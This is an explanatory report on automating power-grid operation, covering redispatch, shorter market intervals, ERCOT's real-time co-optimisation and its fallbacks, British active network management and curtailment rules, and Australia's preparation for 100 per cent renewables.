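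The best evidence is on the amount of energy redispatched. It was higher in 2022 and 2023 than in the years before. The regulator's total then stayed level in 2025 and fell in early 2026. Within that total, cuts to solar plants nearly doubled in 2025. Bottlenecks on local networks caused 35 per cent of all renewable cuts that year, up from 26 per cent. In the sunny second quarter they caused 49 per cent, according to *Redispatching with renewables in the second quarter of 2025* (2025).

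The regulator's reviews do not include the number of instructions. German operators are probably issuing more of them because the shift towards solar and local networks involves smaller plants, but an operator can also instruct a cluster of plants as one. Britain publishes counts of its balancing actions, which have risen steeply, partly because new software made small instructions easy to send.

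The case for automation depends most on how much human effort redispatch takes, and the evidence for this is the weakest. The operators describe more overloaded lines and more complicated patterns, with heavy flows from east to west as well as north to south, which probably makes the work harder. But they give no figures for hours worked, decisions per shift or errors, which would be needed to show that the work is becoming more than staff can handle.

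## Shorter market intervals and real-time co-optimisation in Texas

A schedule treats output as constant over each interval, but wind and sunshine change within it, and the control room has to make up the difference. Shorter intervals leave less to correct but produce more schedules to handle. Where intervals have shrunk to 5 or 15 minutes, software usually chooses among the offers to supply power. In December 2025 Texas extended the calculation it runs every five minutes to include reserves, which engineers had partly managed by hand.

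### What a shorter interval gains and costs

If solar output rises steadily from 600 MW at 8:00 to 1,000 MW at 9:00, an hourly schedule set at the 800 MW average is 200 MW too high at the start of the hour and 200 MW too low at the end.

| Interval | Largest error in the example | Schedules a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 200 MW | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 100 MW | 48 |
| 15 minutes | 50 MW | 96 |
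| 5 minutes | 17 MW | 288 |

Halving the interval halves the error but doubles the number of schedules to compute, check and send, so each further halving removes less error and adds more work. Going from 60 minutes to 30 removes 100 MW of error for 24 extra schedules a day, while going from 10 minutes to 5 removes 17 MW for 144 extra. Shorter intervals also let the software use newer forecasts. Automatic reserves still have to cover changes within the interval, such as those caused by a cloud that passes in two minutes.

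As schedules become more frequent, it becomes impractical for engineers to check them long before it becomes impractical to compute them. ERCOT has more than 1,460 generating units (Drake, 2026, *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*), so setting a target for each unit every five minutes produces over 420,000 targets a day. An engineer who spent just two minutes checking the overall result of each schedule would need 48 minutes a day for hourly schedules and 9.6 hours a day for five-minute schedules.

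The dispatch interval is how often units receive new targets, and the settlement interval is the period over which the market calculates payments. Eastern Australia has long used five-minute dispatch, but until 1 October 2021 it paid generators the average of six dispatch prices. If the price was A$6,000 per megawatt-hour for five minutes and A$60 for the other twenty-five, the average was A$1,050. A battery that supplied 10 MW only during the spike earned about A$875, while a gas plant that started after the spike earned A$1,050 per megawatt-hour for power worth A$60. Under five-minute settlement, the battery would earn A$5,000 in total and the gas plant would earn A$60 per megawatt-hour. The 2021 change gave owners a stronger incentive to respond within five minutes, but it did not change how dispatch was calculated.

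Europe has been moving from hourly to 15-minute products, and its shared day-ahead auction made the change on 30 September 2025. According to *Q&A Stakeholders Workshop* (2025), a document from European system operators, the hourly process for replacement reserves takes about 8,760 optimisation runs a year, compared with about 35,000 for a 15-minute process.

### The Nordic launch of March 2025

Engineers in the Nordic countries used to select balancing offers from a shared list. On 4 March 2025 the four system operators switched from 60-minute manual balancing to 15-minute automated balancing, according to Statnett's *Confirmation of mFRR EAM go live March 4th 2025*. Finland's operator, Fingrid (2024), had described the change as a move from an "operator-centred model" to an "algorithm-centred model".

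Each system operator submits the offers in its areas, the available grid capacity and an estimate of how much balancing power each area will need. A common algorithm then selects the best combination of offers for the whole region. Fingrid's *Business Context* explains that companies can change their offers until 45 minutes before each quarter-hour, and that activation messages go out 7.5 minutes before it. The algorithm therefore works from a forecast of the imbalance. Operators can also activate an offer directly if something changes between runs.

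The operators started three months after the planned date of 3 December 2024. Fingrid's trial runs had no engineer in the loop and used offers that companies had written for the old market, so they could not show how companies would bid in the new one. The day before the launch, the operators raised their automatic reserves from 200–400 MW to 500 MW in each direction as a precaution, according to MNI's *Nordic TSOs to Increase aFRR Procurement to 500MW* (2025). They also set two backup dates in case of extreme weather or a major disruption.

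Prices were erratic after the launch. Montel's *A new chapter for Nordic grid balancing* reports that imbalance prices, which companies pay when they depart from their schedules, reached €2,000 per megawatt-hour in three Swedish zones for a couple of peak hours. Vilnes (2025) reported in *New Nordic back-up scheme sparks uncertainty* that the cost of balancing had risen considerably by the third week. Volatility continued into the second quarter. *Nordic Electricity Market*, by eSett, the company that settles Nordic imbalances, described 90 per cent of the 15-minute prices as reasonable, which leaves an average of nearly two and a half hours a day when they were not.

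Offer size is one cause of extreme prices. If an area needs 10 MW and the cheapest offer is for 50 MW that must be accepted in full or not at all, the algorithm may skip it and take a much more expensive offer that fits. Montel therefore advised companies to submit offers of suitable sizes.

Engineers could still withhold offers that the algorithm had selected, and they did so more than expected. Fingrid's *Change to the price determination principle in the mFRR energy market* explains that the need for balancing had often changed by the time an offer was due to start. The price still followed the algorithm's selection, so an unused offer could set the price for everyone, and Fingrid changed the pricing rule. Fingrid's *Real-time publication of mFRR energy prices has started* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company also began a pilot that publishes each price at the moment of activation.

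The operators' joint rules, Fingrid's *Balancing philosophy* (2025), also provide for manual disconnection of customers or generators. A fallback matters because the data exchange between operators can fail. Fingrid's *Exceptional Nordic activation in the aFRR energy market* (2026) reports that it broke down on 29 March 2026 in the neighbouring market for faster, automatic reserves, and that Finland received no Nordic control signal for those reserves all day.

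### How Texas used to hold reserves

ERCOT was already dispatching energy by computer. Its security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED) program sets a target for each unit every five minutes, and a separate system corrects the frequency every four seconds. But ERCOT assigned reserves through its day-ahead market, which gave the obligations to companies. The companies placed them on particular units, and those assignments stayed fixed in real time. If a company could not meet its obligation, ERCOT held a supplementary auction. SCED could not use some of the reserved capacity until an engineer released it.

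A simple case shows the cost of fixing reserves in advance. Unit A offers 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour and unit B offers 100 MW at $50. Demand is 120 MW, and the grid needs 30 MW of reserve.

| | Reserve fixed on A | Reserve moved to B |
|---|---|---|
| Output of A | 70 MW, costing $1,400 | 100 MW, costing $2,000 |
| Output of B | 50 MW, costing $2,500 | 20 MW, costing $1,000 |
| Total cost per hour | $3,900 | $3,000 |

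Both arrangements hold the same reserve, but the second makes full use of the cheap unit. Choosing A in the day-ahead market might still have been right given the information available then. For example, B might have been scheduled to be out for repairs but returned early.

Holding back too much capacity can cost far more on a real grid. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Board, IMM Debate Ancillary Service Costs* reports that Potomac Economics, the independent firm that monitors ERCOT's markets, found that a new reserve product had "likely" raised the value of real-time energy by at least $8 billion.

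### One calculation for energy and reserves

ERCOT's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B)* (2025) reports that the Texas market's regulator asked for a study of co-optimisation in 2017, and that ERCOT and the market monitor published their findings in 2018. ERCOT completed a closed-loop test of the new dispatch with plant operators in September 2025 and scheduled a second for October to tune the systems (ERCOT, 2025). The reform took effect on 5 December.

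Every five minutes, the software now takes in:

- offers to supply energy and each type of reserve, with a default price where an owner has not submitted one for reserve
- each unit's present output, its limits and how fast it can change
- the energy stored in each battery
- expected demand and the limits on transmission lines
- a demand curve for each type of reserve

In simplified form, it then solves this problem:

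minimise: cost of energy + cost of reserves − value of the reserves held

subject to:

- total output = demand
- output + upward reserve ≤ capacity, for each unit
- flow ≤ limit, for each line

Co-optimisation produces a target output and a reserve award for each unit, along with prices for energy and each type of reserve. Each unit's capacity limit links the two markets, because capacity used to produce energy can't also be held in reserve. ERCOT also now models a battery as a single device that can charge or discharge, whereas it previously treated each one as a generator and a separate consumer.

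The demand curves assign a value to each additional megawatt of reserve, so the software can give up the least valuable reserve when energy is worth more. Under a rigid requirement, it would have to hold the full amount at any cost.

If demand in the example rises to 180 MW, units A and B have only 20 MW left for reserve, 10 MW short of the requirement. If the curve values the last of those 20 MW at $400, serving one more megawatt of demand costs $50 for B's energy and $400 for the lost reserve, so the energy price is $450. ERCOT used to add a separately calculated amount to the energy price when reserves were short. Under co-optimisation, the energy price already includes the value of the lost reserve, as Potomac Economics points out in its *ERCOT IMM Monthly Reports to PUCT* (2026).

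Australia had already combined energy and frequency response in its five-minute dispatch before Texas introduced real-time co-optimisation. Britain's national optimiser also works in five-minute steps, but engineers there treat its targets as advice.

### Forecast savings and the first year

ERCOT forecast wholesale market savings of more than $1 billion a year in an announcement quoted in ENGIE Resources' *ERCOT Rolls Out RTC+B* (2025). *ERCOT Reforms Ace Winter but Iran Conflict and Summer Pose Bigger Test* (Nicholls, 2026) gives a range of $2.5 to $6.4 billion.

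Savings in the wholesale market can be much larger than savings in production costs. In the example with demand at 180 MW, an added battery, C, offers energy at $200 and can hold the whole reserve. With the reserve fixed on A, A supplies 70 MW, B 100 MW and C 10 MW, and C's offer sets the price at $200. With the reserve on C, A and B meet all the demand at a price of $50. Buyers pay $9,000 an hour instead of $36,000, but production costs fall only from $8,400 to $6,000. The other $24,600 of the buyers' saving is income that generators lose.

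There is good evidence that the software moves reserves as intended. Collins (2026), in *Commercial Markets Update*, told ERCOT's board in April that reserves awarded to one unit in the day-ahead market were often reassigned to another in real time, especially for regulation, the reserve that corrects small frequency deviations. Some day-ahead shortages also disappeared when the real-time calculation reassigned the reserves. Batteries provided a larger share of the contingency reserve, while coal, gas and flexible customers provided more of the slower, longer-lasting reserves.

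Engineers also ordered fewer power stations to start outside the market. McDonald (2026) reports in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* that these orders totalled a few hundred unit-hours a year before 2021 and have consistently totalled thousands since. February 2026 was the first month in more than two years without any, but the weather was mild that month, so the reform may not be the only cause. *Preliminary Response to IMM 2025 State of the Markets Report* (Collins, June 2026) lists the initial fall in these orders among the points on which ERCOT and the monitor agree.

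The other results are harder to attribute to the reform. Fewer transmission lines were at their limits in December and January than in November, but the weather differed across the three months, so the comparison is weak evidence. Yes Energy's *6 Months in Review* found lower reserve prices after the reform, excluding the January winter storm. Summer prices were also low despite record demand, but Wamsted and Feaster's *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low* (2026) attributes this to the growth of solar power and batteries.

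The storm was the first test under strain. Average day-ahead reserve prices rose above $100 per megawatt per hour midway through the storm, according to ESS News' *Winter Storm Fern*, but real-time prices were lower than expected. ERCOT issued no low-reserve alerts between the launch and late August, even though summer demand exceeded the old record by about 6 GW.

The first year is an easy test because spare capacity was abundant. Immediately available reserves averaged over 11,000 MW in 2025, compared with about 5,000 MW between 2016 and 2022. Neither of Collins's board updates gives a measured saving. ERCOT could estimate one by rerunning past intervals with reserves fixed as the day-ahead market had assigned them, which would remove the effects of weather and new batteries.

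### Errors and the monitor's objections

ERCOT had to adjust the solver after the launch, and Drake reports that it changed the solver model and tightened the tolerance, which sets how close to the best possible solution the solver must get before it stops. With a loose tolerance, the solver can produce a workable set of targets that costs more than necessary.

Data errors also affected prices in early 2026, though ERCOT did not attribute them to the reform. The day-ahead market used an outdated network model for the first week of February. In the real-time market, outdated fuel values distorted the price caps on a few units' offers from 1 February to 1 March. ERCOT did not correct the prices in either case because it could not reconstruct the right inputs.

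The monitor's main complaint about the new calculation concerns non-spinning reserve, the slowest type. In February, *Independent Market Monitor (IMM) Report* (McDonald, 2026) reported that the market was charging a shortage price for this reserve while holding more than the planned amount. The demand curve extended past the planned amount, so the market kept paying for surplus. This reserve often cost more than the faster types. The monitor wanted ERCOT to end the curve at the planned amount and then redesign it.

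The dispute began before the launch. In *Staff's Response to the 2024 State of the Market Report*, staff at the regulator, PUCT, were open to changing the curves but could find no public filing from 2019 to 2024 in which the monitor had raised concerns about them. That explains why the objection came late in the design, but it doesn't address the objection's merits. ERCOT has included a review of the curves in its remaining work.

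Engineers and stakeholders also disagree with the monitor about how high the software's reserve targets should be. ERCOT sets the amounts with a risk model, and in July 2026 stakeholders learned that a modelling error had led it to procure about 3,700 MW less on average than its method intended. McDonald and Reimers (2026) argue in *IMM Commentary on the 2027 AS Methodology* that a shortfall that large should have caused many alerts if the model were right. One year with few shortages can't establish how often rare shortages happen, but it is evidence against a model that predicts many hours of them.

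McDonald and Reimers also argue that co-optimisation reduces the reserve ERCOT needs to plan for. If a power station trips and batteries use their reserve to replace it, the next five-minute run can assign new reserve to other batteries. They would therefore count all spare capacity in the risk model and aim to avoid disconnecting customers, while accepting some alerts. One of their scenarios has 19.4 hours of alerts a year and no disconnections. They want some shortages because the resulting high prices pay for new plants.

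ERCOT answers that it needs more reserve because renewable output varies and batteries run down. The monitor's argument does depend on the other batteries having enough energy, and McDonald acknowledges that errors in forecasting battery charge are a growing problem when engineers decide whether to start power stations. People, rather than the optimiser, have to settle this dispute by choosing how much risk to accept, as they do for Britain's minimum inertia.

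### When the optimiser fails or is wrong

ERCOT's software sends each set of targets without waiting for an engineer to approve it. Five-minute dispatch therefore has the highest of the four levels of authority described earlier, and the reform extended that authority to the assignment of reserves. In its operating manual, ERCOT (2025) instructs the engineers to make sure that the program has solved and that its solution is reasonable. Because there are well over a thousand units, the engineers can realistically judge totals and obvious anomalies, but not every award.

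They also keep several ways to intervene. The edition that took effect on launch day, ERCOT (2025), lets them run the optimiser again between scheduled runs or add an offset, which makes it produce more or less power than the demand figure calls for. They can telephone companies whose plants are not following their targets. The manual tells them never to change the software's tuning parameters unless support staff direct them to. If frequency stays below 59.91 hertz, their actions escalate:

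| Minutes below 59.91 Hz | Further actions by engineers |
|---|---|
| 10 | Enter an offset, and call on slower reserves if the optimiser has no generation left to raise |
| 15 | Reduce exports and instruct customers with reserve contracts to cut demand |
| 20 | Consider releasing fast reserve from batteries by hand |
| 25 | Disconnect ordinary customers |

An engineer may order that last step without approval from anyone more senior.

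A complete failure of the optimiser is easier to detect. Under the procedure in force since 1 September 2026, the engineer must run the program by hand (ERCOT, 2026). If no new solution appears for 425 seconds (about seven minutes), the system automatically switches to emergency targets and blocks further solutions from reaching the plants. The engineer then monitors the remaining regulation, adjusts the emergency targets as needed and telephones the companies. Normal dispatch resumes when the program is solving properly and the engineer removes the emergency flag.

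A wrong solution that arrives on time does not trigger the 425-second timer. If bad input data produce erroneous results, the engineer has to notice the error and activate the emergency targets by hand. This is harder because a plausible error can go unnoticed. The outdated fuel values of February 2026 remained in use for a month. They distorted offer caps but did not endanger the grid.

If the four-second frequency control fails, the engineer instructs one company with enough spare capacity to hold the frequency with its own plants, and orders others to help if that company starts to run out. The control also suspends itself if frequency falls to 59.5 hertz, and someone has to restart it by hand.

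How well these fallbacks work depends on the time of day. Seven minutes with old targets may do little harm when demand is steady, but if 30,000 MW of solar output fades over three hours in the evening, the grid loses about 1,200 MW in those seven minutes. Regulation has to cover the gap until the engineer raises the emergency targets, which then have to be raised repeatedly until the optimiser works again.

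## Automatic curtailment on distribution networks

Software dispatches the Texas grid without needing approval from ERCOT's engineers, who supervise it. On many British distribution networks, the local lines that serve homes and businesses, software limits the output of individual wind and solar farms with even less human involvement. Engineers call this active network management. It began on the Orkney islands in 2009, long before NESO started to automate dispatch.

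### Why generators accept the limits

A generator with a firm connection can normally export its full capacity at any time. If the local network has no room, the network company must reinforce it, and the generator waits for the work and pays part of the cost. A generator with a flexible connection avoids much of the cost and delay but has to reduce its output when the network is full. National Grid Electricity Distribution's *Active Network Management (ANM)* offers customers this choice where the bottleneck is on the company's own network, which covers the Midlands, south-west England and South Wales.

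Suppose a 10 MW solar farm could sell 10,000 MWh a year at £60 per MWh, and a firm connection would cost an extra £2 million. Losing 5 per cent of its output would cost £30,000 a year, or £900,000 over 30 years, so the flexible connection is cheaper even before counting the income from starting earlier. At 15 per cent the loss would be £2.7 million, and the choice would depend on how long the owner would have to wait for the reinforcement.

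Cornwall Insight explains that owners with the older contracts receive their compensation upfront, through a cheaper connection, and get nothing more when the company limits them. Since 2023, National Grid Electricity Distribution has also offered contracts with a cap on curtailment. According to its *NGED Curtailment Estimator Guidance* (2026), the cap is a number of hours, and the company is liable for any curtailment beyond it. Limits caused by the transmission grid don't count towards the cap, so the owner still bears that risk.

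### From measurement to disconnection

National Grid Electricity Distribution's *NGED Active Network Management Guidance* (2023) describes the full control loop:

1. Instruments measure current, voltage and power across the network and send the readings to a central computer.
2. The computer compares them with a limit for each line and transformer.
3. If a reading is over the limit, the computer works out how much each generator must reduce its output.
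4. It sends each generator a set-point, the most it may export, through a control panel at the site.
5. The panel checks that output has fallen far enough, normally within 30 seconds.
6. If it hasn't, the panel orders the generator down to a preset level, normally zero, and usually allows another 30 seconds.
7. If the generator still doesn't comply, the panel opens its circuit breaker and disconnects it.

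With the default settings, a generator that does not follow its set-point is disconnected after about a minute. That may be too slow after a sudden fault, so the limits in step 2 reserve spare capacity in advance, as preventive redispatch does. If three identical circuits can each carry 12 MVA (roughly 12 MW), the software limits each to 8 MVA. When one trips, the other two share its load and carry 12 MVA each. If the outage lasts, the software lowers their limit to 6 MVA, so that if another trips, the last circuit can carry the load of both.

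If the panel loses contact with the computer, it waits for a set time and then signals the generator to drop to the preset level. The panel sends the set-point to the generator as a current of 4 to 20 milliamps, in which 4 means full export, 12 means zero and 20 means full import. A fault in the wiring between them reads as 0 milliamps, which is outside this range, and the generator should then stop exporting.

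This fallback protects the network at the owner's expense, because the generator stops even if the lines have plenty of room. The preset limit lifts automatically when contact returns, but a generator that the panel has disconnected stays off until someone resets it on site or from the control centre.

### Who has to stop

If generators of 8, 6 and 6 MW share a line that can export 14 MW, they exceed the limit by 6 MW at full output. Last-in-first-out, the rule on British distribution networks, would stop the newest generator, while equal sharing would cut each generator's output by 30 per cent.

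| Generator | Capacity | Cut under last-in-first-out | Cut under equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 8 MW | 0 | 2.4 MW |
| Second | 6 MW | 0 | 1.8 MW |
| Newest | 6 MW | 6 MW | 1.8 MW |

If a fourth generator of 4 MW connects, the excess rises to 10 MW. Under last-in-first-out, the third and fourth generators stop, and the older two still lose nothing. Under equal sharing, every generator's loss rises to about 42 per cent, and the oldest gives up 3.3 MW instead of 2.4 MW. Last-in-first-out therefore protects existing owners, and their lenders, from later arrivals. In *Game-theoretic modeling of curtailment rules and network investments with distributed generation*, Andoni, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out that last-in-first-out may also discourage new projects, while equal sharing interrupts every generator whenever there is an excess. They propose a rule that keeps the shares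 roughly equal but interrupts each generator less often.

Ireland's system operators share cuts proportionally among wind farms and apply the same rule to solar farms, according to *Modelling Renewable Curtailment and Constraints in Ireland's Electricity System* (2026).

Last-in-first-out can also waste energy. Suppose all of the oldest generator's power flows through an overloaded line but only half of the newest one's does. Taking 3 MW off the line requires cutting 3 MW from the oldest or 6 MW from the newest, and under the rule the newest is cut first. Vahabzad, Bruninx and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Capacity Allocation Model for DERs under Non-Firm Connection Agreements*, combined the rule with an optimiser. In simulations on a test network, this reduced curtailment costs by up to 80 per cent compared with simpler methods. But their version of the rule only stops a newer generator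 from getting a larger share of its capacity than an older one, so it allows equal sharing and gives the optimiser more freedom than the strict queue in the British example.

No calculation can settle which rule is best. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) lists economic cost, fair access, social equity and promoting investment among the possible aims, and these can conflict. People choose between these aims when they write the connection contracts, and the software then applies their choice.

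### Orkney and the schemes that followed

By the early 2000s, Orkney had more wind power than its network could carry, and the network was effectively closed to new generators. Researchers at the University of Strathclyde worked with the local network company, now SSEN, to limit wind farms' output automatically instead of laying another cable to the mainland. The university's *Economic and environmental benefits from adoption of active power network management scheme* puts the saving from deferring the cable at £30 million. It gives two counts of the generators connected by 2013: 10 wind farms totalling 17 MW, and 18 wind developments totalling about 26 MW. The university had an interest in the scheme's success because it licensed the technology to a company it had helped to create. Its account omits how much output the wind farms lost.

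The scheme postponed but did not eliminate the need for new network equipment. SSEN plans to start building a substation at Finstown in spring 2027. The substation will become the main link between Orkney's network and the transmission grid.

UK Power Networks, which serves London and the east and south-east of England, now has 500 MW of generation under automatic control. Its *DSO Performance Panel Report* (2026) puts network availability for generators with flexible connections, measured by time or capacity, at 98.6 per cent in 2025–26. The company also calls this measure curtailment efficiency. It was 98.9 per cent in the east and 94.3 per cent in the south-east, but losses at individual sites can be much larger than these averages suggest.

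Losses can change a lot from year to year. Utility Week reported that curtailment of the company's flexible connections fell from 8.7 per cent in 2022–23 to 1 per cent a year later, partly because the company paid customers to use more power at busy times. Engineers can also reduce curtailment by rearranging the network. Near Peterborough, they moved about 5 MW of demand onto a circuit with too much wind and solar power so that the generators could export more.

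National Grid Electricity Distribution's guidance includes a sample estimate in which a wind and battery site would lose 16.6 per cent of its output. The sample assumes that the site would otherwise export at full power all year, which no wind farm does, so it is a poor guide to an owner's likely losses. The company's estimates also assume that every line is in service, and can therefore miss losses during maintenance.

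UK Power Networks estimates that flexible connections saved the owners of 20 projects £104 million in reinforcement costs in 2025–26, or about £5 million each. The estimate assumes that every owner would otherwise have paid for the reinforcement, although some might have built elsewhere or not at all. The company also reports that its generators lost an average of 121 minutes to network outages in 2025, down from 156 the year before. That figure covers outages in general and does not specifically measure failures of the control software.

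### Why no one approves each cut

Active network management operates at the highest of the four levels of authority, yet it has met less resistance than automated dispatch, partly because a mistake usually does little harm. If the software wrongly stops a 10 MW solar farm for an hour, the owner loses about £600 at the price in the earlier example. If it fails to curtail a generator when it should, other protection can still disconnect the overloaded line.

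As with frequency response, owners have also agreed to the arrangement in advance and can check a decision, here against the queue and the flow on the line. Engineers can still step in. On Orkney, SSEN's control room can switch off the whole scheme or a single zone.

The risk remains low only if the schemes don't all fail together. The 500 MW that UK Power Networks controls is well below the 1,800 MW loss that NESO plans for. But in an older count, Cornwall Insight found 1.3 GW connected under such schemes across Britain, and another 3.8 GW whose owners had accepted an offer. If several network companies used the same software, an error in it could stop enough generators at once to threaten the national frequency.

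### When two controllers cancel each other

A local scheme and NESO's control room can undo each other's work even when both operate correctly. Suppose a local line is full and the scheme is holding back several small generators. NESO needs less power from the area, so an engineer instructs a larger generator outside the scheme to cut its output from 20 to 11 MW. The local software detects the 9 MW of spare capacity on the line and lets the small generators produce more, so NESO gets less than the 9 MW reduction it pays for.

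Syed and Emhemed's *ANM* (2023) reports a simulation of this case for National Grid Electricity Distribution and NESO's predecessor. When the instruction ended, the larger generator returned to 20 MW, the line was overloaded again, and the scheme had to cut the small generators a second time. The system operator had known of the risk for years. In its 2015 guidance, Dan's *Active Network Management Schemes*, it particularly welcomed schemes that did not affect units in the Balancing Mechanism.

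The project's remedy was a "hold mode", in which NESO's instruction also goes to the local scheme. The scheme then stops its generators from exporting more in total than they did when the hold began. If one reduces its output, another can export more in its place. In one test, NESO lowered two generators from 20 and 21 MW to 15 MW each, a total reduction of 11 MW. Other generators still offset about 4 MW of that, because the two began to reduce their output before the hold started and the scheme had already let others export more. Starting the hold as soon as output begins to fall would avoid this, but the scheme would need advance notice of the timing.

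The tests covered 20 scenarios, all offline. An early version of the software caused unnecessary curtailment, and the developers revised it. An earlier project estimated that this kind of coordination could save about £44 million a year across the country. The trial produced no estimate of how much generators would lose, because data on past curtailment and prices were not available. Those losses matter because hold mode keeps small generators limited even when their own line has room, and those with older contracts receive no payment for it.

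WSP, Cornwall Insight and Complete Strategy's *Optimal Coordination of Active Network Management Schemes with Balancing Services Markets* (2020) also shortlisted ways to prevent the conflict, such as giving generators better forecasts of when the local scheme will limit them. NESO could then avoid paying for a reduction that the scheme was likely to cancel. Syed and Emhemed caution that forecasts may have to improve a great deal first.

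### MW Dispatch and the small units NESO cannot see

MW Dispatch avoids some of these conflicts by sending NESO's instructions through the local network company. When the transmission grid in southern England is congested, NESO tells the company's system how much generation to remove. The system then dispatches the available generators, according to UK Power Networks' *Regional Development Programmes*. The two control rooms share data, and software warns them when their plans conflict. NESO's *Megawatt Dispatch* presents the service as an option for small generators that lack the flexibility the Balancing Mechanism requires.

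By spring 2026, NESO had used the service with UK Power Networks ten times, for a total of 23.9 MWh, less than a 100 MW battery supplies in 15 minutes at full power. So far the service has mattered more for connections. UK Power Networks says it is helping 47 projects connect earlier, some by as much as ten years. In *New Ancillary Service for Distributed Energy announced by ESO and DNOs*, NESO expected the service to speed up 500 connections totalling over 7.3 GW. The ten small events show that the instructions work, but not how the service would perform with hundreds of generators on a badly congested day.

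NESO planned to move MW Dispatch to the Open Balancing Platform between January and April 2026, so that engineers could use it alongside their other dispatch tools. NESO published the service's operating logic for that platform in June.

NESO also wants to see more of what small units are doing. UK Power Networks now sends it daily outage data for all generators and batteries above 1 MW, which covers nearly 700 sites. Rooftop solar systems and home batteries are far more numerous and harder to monitor. NESO's *Ensuring secure and affordable clean power by 2030 and beyond* announced a plan to improve visibility and access, with a consultation open until April 2026. Better visibility would improve forecasts even if NESO never controlled these units directly.

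### Rooftop solar in Australia

Australian network companies apply similar limits to homes. Suppose 100 homes share a transformer that can take 200 kW of exports on the worst afternoon of the year, when solar output is high and demand is low. A fixed limit has to be low enough for that afternoon, so each home may export only 2 kW all year. With a dynamic limit, the company recalculates the spare capacity and sends new limits to the homes' inverters. If the transformer can take 600 kW on another afternoon, each home may export 6 kW. The limit applies only to exports, so a household can still use its own solar power.

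Equal limits may not make the best use of the network, because exports from some homes raise the voltage more than exports from others. *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (2026) simulated the trade-off on a test network with 59.7 MWh of renewable energy available. Limits based only on the network's physical capacity wasted 2.1 MWh, and spreading the losses more fairly raised this to 5.8 MWh.

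Inverters can also respond to the voltage at the home without waiting for a new limit. SA Power Networks, South Australia's main network company, told UK Power Networks that it used smart inverters in this way. It also said the solution had to be in place before the problem appeared. UK Power Networks has instead tested payments to customers for changing their electricity use, in trials that included over 500 instructions.

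The emergency backstop lets the authorities turn down or switch off rooftop solar across a wide area when the whole grid has too little demand to run securely. Unlike dynamic limits, which work routinely and automatically, it is a last resort that people decide to use, though automatic equipment carries out the order. Human approval makes sense here because the shortage of demand usually builds up over hours and a mistaken order would affect many homes at once. Dynamic limits can't replace the backstop, because every street can be within its own limit while the grid as a whole has more solar power than it can use.

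## Australia's preparation for 100 per cent renewable operation

For half an hour in October 2023, wind, sunshine and water could have supplied 99.7 per cent of the electricity used in eastern Australia. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) is preparing that grid, the National Electricity Market, to stay secure when renewables supply all of its electricity. Coal stations still provide many of the services that keep the grid stable, but AEMO expects half of them to retire within ten years.

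### One half hour or a whole year

AEMO's goal is 100 per cent instantaneous renewables, measured over half an hour, so a grid could reach it on a mild, sunny Sunday and still burn coal that night. Over the whole June quarter of 2026, renewables supplied 42.1 per cent of generation, a record for that time of year, according to AEMO's *Renewables, batteries continue to reshape energy markets* (2026).

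AEMO's goal was to be able to "manage 100% instantaneous penetration of renewables" by 2025, according to its website, as quoted in Renew Economy's *Chart of the day*. Open Electricity's *How we measure renewables capacity contribution and confusion* notes that when AEMO's chief executive announced the goal, some commentators mistook it for a plan to run a fully renewable power system by that year. The date has passed, and some of the necessary equipment is still missing.

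| Date | Record half-hourly share |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 72.1% |
| Last quarter of 2024 | 75.6% |
| 22 September 2025 | 77.2% |
| 11 October 2025 | 78.6% |

The last figure comes from PV Tech's *Clean energy conquers coal as Australia’s NEM delivers historic 51% renewables quarter*. Vorrath (2026) reports in *Rooftop solar records continue to tumble, as sunny Spring sets new high* that a year later, sunny weather brought a run of new records, including one for renewable output across the eastern grid. A record output in megawatts isn't necessarily a record share, because demand may also have been higher.

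AEMO's *Engineering Roadmap FY2025 Priority Actions Report* (2024) explains why the actual renewable share peaked at 72.1 per cent in October 2023, although the potential share was 99.7 per cent. If the market price falls below a solar farm's offer, the dispatch software leaves some of the farm's output unused. Such market responses accounted for 68 per cent of unused large-scale wind and solar output in 2023, and network limits accounted for most of the rest. Coal stations often keep running when prices are low because stopping and restarting is expensive. The records are therefore a mild test of the grid, because the market has usually held the renewable share down before security limits did.

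South Australia has gone further than the eastern grid as a whole. Renewables reached 98.7 per cent of the state's generation on 10 September 2025, according to AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q3 2025* (2025), after AEMO reduced the minimum number of synchronous generators there to one under defined conditions. The state can also produce more renewable power than it uses, with Renew Economy reporting a record of 155.3 per cent of demand. It exports the surplus to neighbouring states, which the eastern grid as a whole cannot do because it has no neighbouring grid.

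### From the Engineering Roadmap to the Transition Plan

In December 2022 AEMO published the *Engineering Roadmap to 100% Renewables*, a list of 174 actions needed before the grid could run on renewables alone for the first time. AEMO then set priorities each year. It completed 17 of its 18 priorities for the year to June 2024, then set 37 for the following year with the help of a government grant of up to A$15 million. For the year to June 2026 it set 29, which also covered Western Australia's separate grid, according to Energy-Storage.News' *AEMO sets grid-forming BESS as a priority action for 2026* (2025).

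These counts are a poor guide to how ready the grid is. The completed actions included papers on inertia, a study of running Tasmania entirely on inverters, and a specification for grid-forming inverters. This work is useful preparation, but the equipment still has to be built.

The Transition Plan for System Security (TPSS) deals more directly with equipment and deadlines. A 2024 rule requires AEMO to publish it every year. It is organised around "transition points", which are events, such as the closure of a coal station, that force a change in how AEMO runs the grid. The December 2025 edition merged four security reports. AEMO promised in *Stakeholder feedback informs early development of the 2026 TPSS* (2026) to add the Engineering Roadmap's future actions to the next edition, planned for December 2026, after companies asked for a clearer view of whether the grid would be ready for each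 transition point.

### What is ready and what is late

| Requirement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Running South Australia with one synchronous generator | Met, under defined conditions |
| Synchronous condensers in New South Wales | Late |
| Batteries in place of synchronous machines for minimum system strength | Open, with a trial under way |
| Emergency control of rooftop solar | South Australia tests it yearly, but Queensland needs more |
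| Restarting the grid without coal stations | Open, with trials planned |
| Stable voltage with a lot of small-scale solar | Open, after unexplained oscillations |

System strength is causing the most trouble. Part of it is fault current, the surge into a short circuit that lets protection devices detect the fault. A synchronous machine can briefly supply several times its rated current, but an inverter can supply only slightly more than its rating because more would overheat its switches. Network companies therefore buy synchronous condensers to supply fault current.

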